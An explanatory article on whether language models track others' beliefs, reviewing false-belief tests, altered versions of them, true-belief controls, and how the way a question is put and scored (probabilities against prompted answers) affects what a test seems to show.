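# Does a language model know what others believe when its answers fail to show it?

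## What does a false-belief test ask, and what can a wrong answer mean?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. People rely on it whenever they talk. A speaker leaves out what the listener already knows, and a lie works only if the liar has some idea of what the other person believes. Over the past few years, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to find out whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a similar ability. They have mostly used the false-belief task, a test for young children. It consists of a story in which a character misses a change, followed by a question whose right answer is what the character wrongly believes.

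Researchers use a false-belief test to find out whether a model can track what a character believes, but its answers don't always show this. A model may track the belief correctly and still answer wrongly because the question is awkward. Another may score well just by naming the first place the story mentions.

### The Maxi story and its controls

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi. In the version in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in the blue kitchen cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother takes the chocolate out, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Where will Maxi look when he comes home? The right answer is the blue cupboard, and to give it a child has to set aside their own knowledge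 of where the chocolate is. In the original sample, none of the three- and four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

One right answer is weak evidence, because a child could pass by always pointing to the cupboard that came first in the story or by assuming that people in such stories are always mistaken. Researchers therefore add a true-belief control, the same story except that the character sees the change, so belief and reality agree. If Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, the right answer becomes the green cupboard, and both habits give the wrong one. The control also helps detect misreading, which is why *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the true-belief story as a baseline. A model that cannot say where Maxi will look after he watches the move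 has probably not followed the story, so its failure on the false-belief version is little evidence about its theory of mind.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Suppose Maxi secretly watches through the window. He knows where the chocolate is, but his mother believes he thinks it is in the blue cupboard. Psychologists call hers a second-order belief, and further layers are possible. The review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) cites a study in which OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 did better than people on questions with six layers.

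### Noor and the oat milk

Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy with something else, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Does Noor believe that the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk? The answer is almond milk if the story adds a sentence in which she sees the swap, and oat milk if it adds one in which she does not.

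Noor comes from BigToM, a test set that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. They started from a causal chain in which perceptions shape beliefs, and beliefs and desires together lead to actions. They turned this chain into a story template whose slots include the setting, the character's desire, what she first perceives, the belief she forms, an event that changes things, a sentence in which she notices the event and a sentence in which she does not. GPT-4 filled 200 templates. By choosing which sentences to include, the researchers could change what the character sees and keep the rest word for word the same. They drew 25 conditions from each template, for 5,000 test items.

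In some conditions, the question is what the character believes, given what she saw. In others, it is what she will do. In the hardest conditions, the story describes her action but not whether she noticed the change, so the test-taker has to infer her belief from her behaviour. If Noor calmly pours the milk into the customer's cup, she presumably still thinks it is oat milk. In a further control, an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, replaces the swap.

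Gandhi and colleagues counted a false-belief answer as a success only if the model had also passed the matching true-belief item, because a model that overlooked the swap would also give the correct false-belief answer, "oat milk". With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 passed 97% of the belief items by this standard. When the story stated that Noor believed the pitcher held oat milk, the figure fell to 90%, because accuracy on the true-belief items dropped from 99% to 91%. That sentence lowered most other models' scores more, apparently because they kept answering with the stated belief after the character had seen that it was false. GPT-4 also scored lower on other types of question. Without the stated belief, it passed 79% of the items that asked for an action. It passed 40% of the backward items, which people also found hard, answering 82% correctly in the true-belief condition and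 72% in the false-belief condition.

### How a language model arrives at "oat"

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After the words "Noor believes the pitcher contains", a model might give "oat" a probability of 0.5 and "almond" 0.4. If the program picked "oat", someone who saw only the answer would not know that "almond" was almost as probable.

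Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads, of which there are usually many side by side, carry information between positions in the text: at the word "she", a head may give a high weight to the earlier word "Noor" and bring information over from there. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The layer adds the results to the vector that came in, so that, leaving out some technical detail,

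vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it, information that an early layer computed, such as the fact that Noor was looking away, can stay available to later ones. At the last position, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the vectors that the parts of the network produce along the way. If a model tracks Noor's belief at all, the information has to be somewhere in these activations.

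Developers train language models in stages. A base model has learned only to continue text. It may well answer a question, but it may also follow it with another question, as in a quiz. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow requests, often using people's ratings of its answers. Many recent systems are also reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before the answer.

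### Competence and performance

Competence is a system's underlying knowledge or capacity. An English speaker still knows English while she is asleep. Performance is what the system does on a given occasion, under the demands and limits it faces then. The same speaker may garble a sentence because she is tired or somebody interrupts her.

The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who drew the distinction in 1965. Whether it applies to language models is disputed. The distinction sorts test results into four combinations.

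| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability present** | A model derives Noor's belief from what she saw. It answers "oat milk" when she missed the swap and "almond milk" when she saw it. | A base model gives "oat" a higher probability than "almond", but when the test demands the letter of an option it continues with another quiz question. |
| **Ability absent** | A model names the first milk in the story. Noor missed the swap, so "oat milk" happens to be right. | A model names the last milk in the story and answers "almond milk", although Noor missed the swap. |

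An experimenter who has only the answers can see which column a model falls into but has to infer the row. The true-belief control helps a good deal with right answers, since a model that always names the first milk will fail when Noor sees the swap. The control helps much less with wrong answers. A model that answers "almond milk" in both versions of the story may have no notion of Noor's belief, or it may have worked out the belief but failed to use it in its answer.

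Van Duijn and colleagues describe the human counterpart, a child who fails the test because she does not understand the wording of the question. They warn against seeing human abilities in a model too readily. They also warn against dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a recognisably human way, or holding the model to a standard that people would not meet either. For example, experimenters often give human participants instructions and practice trials but give models neither.

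### Where an answer about Noor can go wrong

To answer correctly when Noor has missed the swap, a system has to get several things right.

1. **Registering what she saw.** The story has to yield the fact that Noor was not looking. This can take knowledge of the world more than knowledge of minds. Gandhi and colleagues report that GPT-4 failed some stories about transparent containers until they added a line saying that the character could see through them.
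2. **Deriving her belief.** From the fact that she filled the pitcher with oat milk and noticed nothing afterwards, it follows that she still believes it holds oat milk.
3. **Keeping her belief apart from reality.** The pitcher holds almond milk and Noor believes it holds oat milk. Both have to remain available, each attached to the right thing.
4. **Selecting her belief when asked.** "What does Noor believe is in the pitcher?" and "What is in the pitcher?" share most of their words and call for different answers.
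5. **Putting it in the required format.** The test may accept only a letter, or only one of two words.

The listed steps follow from the logic of the task, but a given model may not go through anything like them. A model that relies on a surface pattern skips most of them.

The failures have different implications for competence. A model that cannot derive Noor's belief, or that confuses it with the real contents of the pitcher, lacks part of theory of mind. A model that fails because of the format has run into a task demand, which is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Failures of selection are harder to classify. If the belief is present in the activations but never affects an answer, one may call this a hidden ability, or doubt that something the model never uses is an ability.

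### Kosinski's study

The Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski started the public debate with an experiment that he first posted in February 2023 and revised several times. A later version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), gave 40 newly written tasks to 11 models, from GPT-1 (2018) to GPT-4. Half of the tasks were built like the Maxi story, and the other half used misleading labels. In one label task, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label and does not look inside.

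Each task had eight scenarios: the false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a reversed version of each with the two contents or places swapped. In the three controls for Sam's story, she opened the bag, the label was correct, or a cousin told her what was inside. After each scenario, the model completed one sentence about the real state of affairs and one about the character's belief. In Sam's belief sentence, she phones a friend to say she has found a bag full of something. GPT-4 completed this with "chocolate" in all 1,000 runs of the false-belief story. When Sam had opened the bag first, it answered "popcorn" in 88.5% of runs and "chocolate" in the rest.

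A model solved a task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those with labels and 60% of those with a moved object. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022, each solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved none. In Kosinski's comparison with an analysis of 178 studies of children, GPT-4 performed at the level of six-year-olds. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), has the same main results.

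Davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks in their original form, 60% after the stories were revised at reviewers' request, and 20% once true-belief controls were added. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. Kosinski takes this as a sign that GPT-4's answers were robust, because a superficial pattern that fits the false-belief story would have to produce a different answer in the controls. He also concedes that recall of similar stories, or some unknown pattern in the language, probably explains some of the correct answers.

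Part of the fall comes from the scoring rule, though, because a task counts as passed only if all 16 sentences are correct. A respondent who completed each sentence correctly 90% of the time, with independent slips, would pass only about 19% of tasks. At 98% per sentence, the pass rate would be about 72%. A real model's slips are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a score of 20% could come from a model that has no grasp of belief and passes some tasks by shortcuts, or from one that usually tracks beliefs correctly and slips now and then. The rule also weakens the comparison with children, since studies of children seldom use one so strict.

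### Newer models

The strongest models now have little trouble with standard false-belief questions, and this was already nearly true of GPT-4. For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 questions from scratch so that none could have been in a model's training data. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, 20 graduate students, on the false-belief questions, but lower overall across the eight kinds of task (75.3% against 85.4%). Chen and colleagues do not find the false-belief result surprising, because such stories follow a fixed pattern and training data contain many of them.

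The evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is somewhat indirect. Van Duijn and colleagues write that current frontier models perform on a par with humans across different tests, but the studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, also write that models often match or exceed humans on story tasks, but they cite earlier work, and their own experiments with GPT-5 used games. Models far stronger than GPT-4 are unlikely to do worse on Maxi and Noor, so it is reasonable to assume that they match humans on plain items. But newer models don't necessarily do better. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which accuracy on theory-of-mind benchmarks tended to fall as reasoning models produced longer reasoning. The classic stories are also all over the internet with their answers,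 so we learn little about a recent model when it passes one.

It still matters what a wrong answer means, partly because many models still give wrong answers. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small model, could choose actions that fitted what others in a simulated situation believed. Its accuracy was low throughout, and no higher for simple beliefs than for second-order ones. Small models also matter more to research than their abilities suggest, because experiments on activations need a model whose inner workings can be inspected, and many of those models are small.

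A model that can name a belief may also fail to use it when making a choice. Sohail and colleagues had models play a repeated game in which points depend on guessing what an opponent expects. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when the prompt told it to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so whatever competence it had was presumably the same too.

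Models that pass a standard false-belief story have failed versions with small changes, such as a see-through bag in place of an opaque one. Each failure could mean that the model lost track of the character's belief or that it had never followed it.

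## What do altered false-belief tests show?

A language model can answer a false-belief question correctly without working out what anybody believes, by using a shortcut, a surface pattern that happens to give the right answer. To test for this, researchers change a standard story slightly, so that most of the words stay the same but the right answer is different. A model that relies on a shortcut should then answer incorrectly.

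### Shortcuts to the right answer

One shortcut is to recall the answer from memory, since a model may have seen the Maxi story and its answer during training. Researchers call this data contamination, and Keller and Eisenmann consider it likely that GPT-4's training data included the older test sets. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has not published the data. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, found that models tended to do best on the oldest test sets. Contamination could explain this, but so could researchers writing harder tests as models improved.

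New stories that keep the plot of the standard test rule out word-for-word recall. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) wrote such stories for *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B still answered nearly all of them correctly. Recall of the plot is harder to rule out. If a model has learned that whoever leaves the room will look for the object in its original location, it can still answer correctly when the character and the cupboard are new.

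Other shortcuts depend on position. Stories about a moved object usually mention the final place last, so a model that repeats the last place mentioned will pass the true-belief controls and fail the false-belief items. A model that always names the original place does the reverse. The invented scores below are for matched pairs of a false-belief story and its true-belief control. A model passes a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Guesses and slips are independent.

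| Way of answering | False-belief items | True-belief controls | Average | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the original place | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always names the present place | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses between the two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Works out the belief but slips on one item in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

On false-belief items alone, the model that always names the original place beats the one that works out the belief.

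Some real models come fairly close to the first row. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 on a reworded set of moved-object stories. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 100% on the false-belief items and 36% on the true-belief items, while GPT-4o scored 38.5% and 80.5%. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, from low to high, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% and its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. This change looks more like a growing tendency to assume that people are mistaken than a better grasp of what they believe.

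### Ullman's alterations

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to Kosinski's first results within weeks, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took two of Kosinski's stories and altered each in four ways. He tested the version of GPT-3.5 that had done best in Kosinski's study and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible next words.

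One test used a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes the bag is full of, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% and "popcorn" 0%. Ullman then made the bag transparent. Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn, so the right answer is now "popcorn". The model gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

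The model also had to complete a second sentence, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating something. For the original story, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 82% and "popcorn" 14%. With the transparent bag, it favoured the right answer, giving "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. So the change affected the model's output, but only in one of the two sentences. Ullman had at first reported a failure on the second sentence too. As far as he could tell, an extra space in his prompt had put "chocolate" ahead with 53%. A probability that shifts this much because of a space is weak evidence about what the model knows, whichever answer it favours.

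In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. In the original version, the model gave "basket" a probability of 98%, whether the sentence was about where John thinks the cat is or where he will look for it. The table lists all eight alterations, with the probability of the wrong answer for each kind of sentence.

| Change | What it was meant to isolate | Wrong answer, belief sentence | Wrong answer, other sentence |
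|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | Whether seeing the contents outweighs a label | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Whether a label informs only those who can read it | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Belief based on what others say | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Knowledge of one's own actions | 87% | 63% |
| John's containers are transparent | Whether John can see where the cat now is | 94% | 90% |
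| The cat is on the containers, not in them | The same, when the reader has to infer it from one small word | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Belief about a move that John did not see | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Whether the answer depends on whose belief it is | 99% | 54% |

In every row, the wrong answer was more likely after a sentence containing "believes" or "thinks". In none of the eight altered stories should the character end up with the false belief from the original, so a model that simply named the real contents or the real place would never give the wrong answer. Seven are true-belief controls in unusual forms. In the other, Sam can neither read the label nor see inside, so she has no particular reason to expect chocolate or popcorn. Passing any of the eight is therefore little evidence that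 a model tracks beliefs unless it also passes the original story.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. In his analogy, a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. We would suspect that it had memorised the easy answers, rather than say it had learned to multiply with over 99% success. The analogy is a good one, but many people who know how to multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. A failure shows that the general method is missing only if nothing else in the item explains it, and Ullman allows that the cat on the box may have exposed a weakness in understanding scenes or spatial relations.

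### GPT-4 on the altered stories

Ullman's evidence came from two stories and one model. Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, which covered moved objects, social interactions between geometric shapes, people's motives and reactions, the logic of "knows" and "thinks", tactless remarks, and a new set of altered false-belief stories. No model did well on everything. Google's Flan-T5-xxl answered 96% of the questions about shapes correctly. On tactless remarks, the best score for whole stories was 27%, slightly below the 30% that a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

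The altered set has up to four versions of each of Kosinski's stories, following Ullman's pattern, plus true-belief controls for the label stories, for a total of 183 items. The prompts for the GPT models included one worked example from another test and asked them to choose an option. GPT-4 got 97.5% on the original moved-object stories and 83.3% when somebody had told the character about the move. It got 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It got 0% when the containers were transparent, and also when the objects were on the containers instead of in them.

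An older model, davinci-002, scored higher than GPT-4 on three of these alterations: 93.8% for the other person, 71.4% for "on" and 66.7% for transparent containers. It probably did not understand belief any better. A model can pass these items by naming the object's real location, so an older model that tended to do that would pass many of them and fail the original stories. Accuracy on the original stories did rise from older to newer models.

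GPT-4 did not always name the original place, although its scores of 97.5% and 0% resemble the first row of the invented table. It was mostly right when somebody told the character about the move, and a model that always named the original place would have failed those items. GPT-4 could use what a character had heard, but apparently not what the character could see. The samples are small, with 73 moved-object items spread over five categories.

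Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow shortcuts, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. They also suggest two causes that have little to do with theory of mind. People seldom write down the obvious, so training text may contain more surprising outcomes than ordinary ones, such as a character seeing popcorn and believing it is popcorn. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, which may lead a model to treat every detail in a story, such as a label, as relevant.

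Under their strict standard, a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. People would not meet that standard. Strachan and colleagues gave altered items like Ullman's to 757 people, who also failed half of the alterations. The GPT models failed much as they had in earlier studies, but without the human results, all of those failures would have looked like a difference between machines and people.

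### Does the failure lie in reasoning about belief?

When the container is transparent, the reader of the story has to infer that the character knows what is inside. This requires knowing that people can see through the container, that someone reading its label is also looking at it, and that someone looking at it will recognise the contents.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested the steps one at a time with a method they call SCALPEL. The experimenter states one missing inference in the story and checks whether accuracy improves. If it does, the model was probably failing to make that inference by itself. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They ran 14 such stories 20 times each,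 swapping contents and labels so that familiar pairings would not distort the result. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container, no further help | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| "See-through" in place of "transparent" | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Adds that anyone can see inside | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
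| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54.3% | 89.6% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27.1% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped, though both models still chose the label more than half the time. Adding that she recognised the contents produced a large improvement, mainly in GPT-4.

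Pi and colleagues added the last two wordings afterwards to test other explanations, and ran them only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used. A sentence of the same length about recognising the label raised GPT-4's accuracy only to 27.1%, so the extra distance between the label and the question is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Any mention of Anna's mental state might also help. The "visualises" sentence accounts for 35 of the 69 percentage points that GPT-4 gained, so part of the effect may come from drawing attention to what is inside.

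These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 was just matching the story to a familiar pattern, because the reworded stories are no closer to the standard ones than Ullman's were. But once the story states that Anna recognises the ice cream, the model no longer has to infer what she knows from what she sees, and Pi and colleagues acknowledge that this inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. GPT-4 could use Anna's knowledge when it was stated but often did not infer it, so its failure was narrower than Ullman's results suggested but still partly a failure of theory of mind.

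Other difficult tests also leave it unclear whether models fail because they can't track beliefs. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a search program to generate complicated stories that would challenge the models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9%, but they identify unreliable tracking of the state of the world as one cause. A model may therefore fail to say who knows where an object is because it has lost track of the object.

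### What a fair item needs

A test item that separates belief tracking from shortcuts has to meet several requirements.

- **Two candidate answers.** If only one place or colour appears in the story, a model can pass by copying it. For *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), researchers gave a small model items about colours. It scored 94% when the story contained one colour and 28% when it contained two.
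- **Random order of mention.** The right answer should come last in about half of the items. Repeating the last place mentioned then gives no advantage.
- **A matched true-belief control.** The two stories should differ only in whether the character knows about the change, and a pass should require both answers to be right. Shapira and colleagues had no plain true-belief versions of their moved-object stories, which makes GPT-4's 0% harder to interpret.
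- **New stories.** Ullman refused to publish a program for generating more alterations because future models could train on its output, and he apologised in a footnote for having probably spoiled his own examples. Where training data is public, researchers can check. For *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), they searched the data behind the open models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and confirmed that their 12 scenarios were not in it.
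- **A human baseline on the same items.** People answered 83% of the false-belief questions in those 12 scenarios correctly, so even on standard items the human standard can be well short of 100%. On altered items, it may be lower still.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, so their scores on altered stories are mainly of historical interest. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) still lists failure on slightly altered stories as a common finding, but it cites only work by Ullman and by Shapira and colleagues for this.

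De Haan and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's eight alterations and reported scores on seven of them for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They gave credit for both the answer and the reasoning. All four models got full or partial marks on nearly every label question, and full marks when a character had heard about the move by phone. But they failed almost completely on two alterations. In one, Lin moves Adu's flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium while Adu is at school. GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none. In the other, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, and no model got any marks. In its reasoning summary, Claude described this story as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

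That remark sounds like recall of the plot. De Haan and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The test item may also be flawed. In Ullman's version of the "on" story, John looks around the room. The new version leaves this out and ends with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A person who took the question to be about the moment Adu walks in might well answer "on the chest". De Haan and colleagues used only one story for each alteration and did not test people.

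Recent models perform better in more carefully controlled tests. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) used matched true- and false-belief scenarios in which models responded by choosing an action. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to answer without written reasoning. The best models that could reason first were nearly perfect, and people also did well. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) moved the containers, so the original container was no longer in its original position. GPT-5 almost always chose the container that fitted the character's belief, whereas GPT-4o often chose the container now in the old position.

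The best recent models no longer seem to depend on naming the original place, at least in these tests. Their answers about the transparent bag and the flower on the suitcase remain unexplained. Giving both people and models a version in which Adu looks at the suitcase and recognises his flower would help show whether the models fail to infer what he sees or just read the question differently.

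## How much does the result depend on how the question is put?

A model can also fail a false-belief test because of how the researcher collects its answer. It may look right when the researcher reads its probabilities, but wrong on the same story when it must choose option A or B. Wording matters too, and the verb "thinks" makes a large difference on belief items.

### Four ways to take an answer

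In a story from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Sean puts his book in a box (the start place) and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket (the end place). When Sean comes back and wants to continue reading, he should believe that the book is still in the box.

A researcher can let the model write freely and then judge what it wrote, or ask it to choose between lettered options. A researcher can also show it a sentence and ask for a judgement about the sentence. Linguists call such questions metalinguistic, because they use language to ask about language. With the log-odds measure, the researcher asks nothing. The model reads the story and the start of a sentence, "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the researcher looks up the probabilities it gives to the two places as the next word:

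log-odds = log P(start place) − log P(end place).

A positive value means that the model gives the higher probability to the start place, which is the right answer to the false-belief story. If Sean watches Anna move the book, the value should be negative.

The probabilities below are invented, and all four rows describe one model and the false-belief story.

| Method | What the model reads after the story | Probabilities | Result |
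|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Sean thinks the book is in the" | "living" 0.30, "box" 0.12, "basket" 0.04 | It writes "living room": unusable |
| Multiple choice | A question with the options A (basket) and B (box) | "A" 0.60, "B" 0.30 | It picks A: wrong |
| Judgement about a sentence | "Is 'Sean thinks the book is in the box' a likely ending?" | "No" 0.50, "Yes" 0.40 | It answers "No": wrong |
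| Log-odds | "Sean thinks the book is in the" | "box" 0.12, "basket" 0.04 | log 0.12 − log 0.04 = 1.10: right |

The log-odds suggest that this model can follow Sean's belief, since it gives the box three times the probability of the basket, though someone who saw only the written answers would conclude that it cannot. However, the two places together have a probability of only 0.16, and the measure ignores everything else the model might have written. It also needs a true-belief control, because the model may favor the word "box" whatever Sean believes.

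The table mixes two separate choices. The researcher chooses what the model reads, such as a sentence to finish or a question, and how to score the output, by the word the model produces or by the probabilities of fixed candidates. A researcher can compute log-odds for "A" and "B" just as well as for "box" and "basket". Many experiments on question format change only what the model reads and score by probability throughout, so they give little evidence about what happens when a model has to write its own answer.

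If the model splits "garage" into two tokens, the researcher adds their log probabilities to get the log probability of the word. A short word can also be the beginning of a longer one, as "box" is of "boxcar", so *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* corrects the probabilities to count only the complete word.

### Probabilities against prompted judgements

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether a model's judgements about sentences agree with the probabilities it gives to them. They used six models: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, the largest with 3 billion parameters (numbers set during training), and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For each of four tasks, they compared a direct measure of the model's probabilities with three prompts that worded the question differently.

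| Task | Example | Direct measure | Prompted measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | A butterfly has four large "wings" | Probability of "wings" | The same, after asking which word comes next |
| Choose the plausible word | The archer released the "arrow" or "interview" | Which word is more probable | The same, after a question that names both words |
| Judge one sentence | "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" | Which sentence is more probable | "Yes" against "No" when asked if each is good English |
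| Compare two sentences | The same pair | The same | "1" against "2" when asked which is better |

Hu and Levy nearly always got the best results by measuring a model's probabilities directly instead of prompting it for an answer. The two methods agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from next-word prediction. The models judged grammar better when the prompt showed both sentences of a pair than when it showed one at a time, except when they performed at chance. Hu and Levy conclude that failing when prompted does not show that a model lacks the knowledge, and they propose treating the probabilities as the measure of its competence.

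Prompting sometimes worked better than the direct measure. The smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best when the prompt told it to act as a writing assistant. In a small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese, a version of GPT-3.5 chose the grammatical sentence about 60% of the time by the direct measure and about 80% of the time when prompted. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some Chinese text in its input before its probabilities for a Chinese sentence are informative. So a model can also do poorly on the direct measure despite having the knowledge being tested.

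None of the four tasks is about beliefs. The result applies only partly to a question like "Where does Sean think the book is?", because that question is about Sean and not about a sentence. A model could judge sentences poorly and still answer it correctly.

### Why small models lose more

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, started from an idea in research on children that demanding tests hide more of a younger child's ability than an older child's. If the same holds for models, the gap between easy and demanding tests of the same ability should be largest in the weakest models. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

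Two of their tasks compared answering freely with choosing between fixed answers. In one, the model had to continue a pattern of digits. The other used trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer that comes to mind is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. The other two tasks compared a prompted judgement with a direct probability, one for the last word of a short passage and the other for grammar.

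The demanding method generally gave lower scores, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This narrowing was statistically significant in every task except the trick questions. But for the Pythia models, which were trained on far less text than most of the others, the gap stayed about the same at every size on the digit patterns and the trick questions.

Hu and Frank found a similar pattern within a single open model, OLMo 7B, which they tested at ten points during its training. When they measured the probability of the last word directly, it soon reached a high level and stayed there. When they asked for the word in a prompt, its probability rose more slowly, so a researcher who used only the prompt would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did.

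Hu and Frank suggest that larger models are better able to interpret a question, or to retain a result while reading the words that follow it. Both suggestions are plausible. The prompted version of the word task adds an instruction that the model must connect with the passage, and a small model may have little capacity for this. But Hu and Frank did not examine the models' internal workings, and they describe their notion of a task demand as informal.

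Some of the gap may come from guessing. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, but one that writes at random will almost never produce "$1.50", so a weak model can show a large gap without any hidden ability. On the trick questions, the smaller models slightly favored the correct answer over the intuitive one, but they favored odd answers much more than either. They probably hadn't overcome a bias toward the intuitive answer, since they showed little sign of one. The result for last words doesn't have this problem, because Hu and Frank scored it by the probability of one word, not by a choice between answers.

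Hu and Frank mention theory of mind in their introduction but do not test it. Both papers make it likely that format can hide what a small model knows about beliefs, but neither shows that it does.

### The 192 passages

The direct evidence on beliefs comes mostly from one set of items. Trott and colleagues wrote 12 stories like Sean's, with 16 versions of each. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move, which place the story mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Every story mentions each place twice, and the balanced order rules out shortcuts based on position.

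"Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?" tested one model, text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. In each passage an object is moved from one place to another, and a character, here called Sean, either watches the move or doesn't. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about where Sean goes to find the object, and the test compares the probabilities the model gives to the two places. On average, the model gave the original place a lower probability relative to the new one when Sean had watched the move, as it should. It gave the higher probability to the right place, the one where Sean would believe the object to be, in 74.5% of the passages. People who finished the same sentences with a word of their own were right 82.7% of the time.

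That model is no longer available. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 open models, whose weights anyone can download, on the same passages and found that 14 were sensitive to what the character knew. The best models scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, and the average was 56.4%, not far above chance. Scores were about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. After accounting for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a clear difference.

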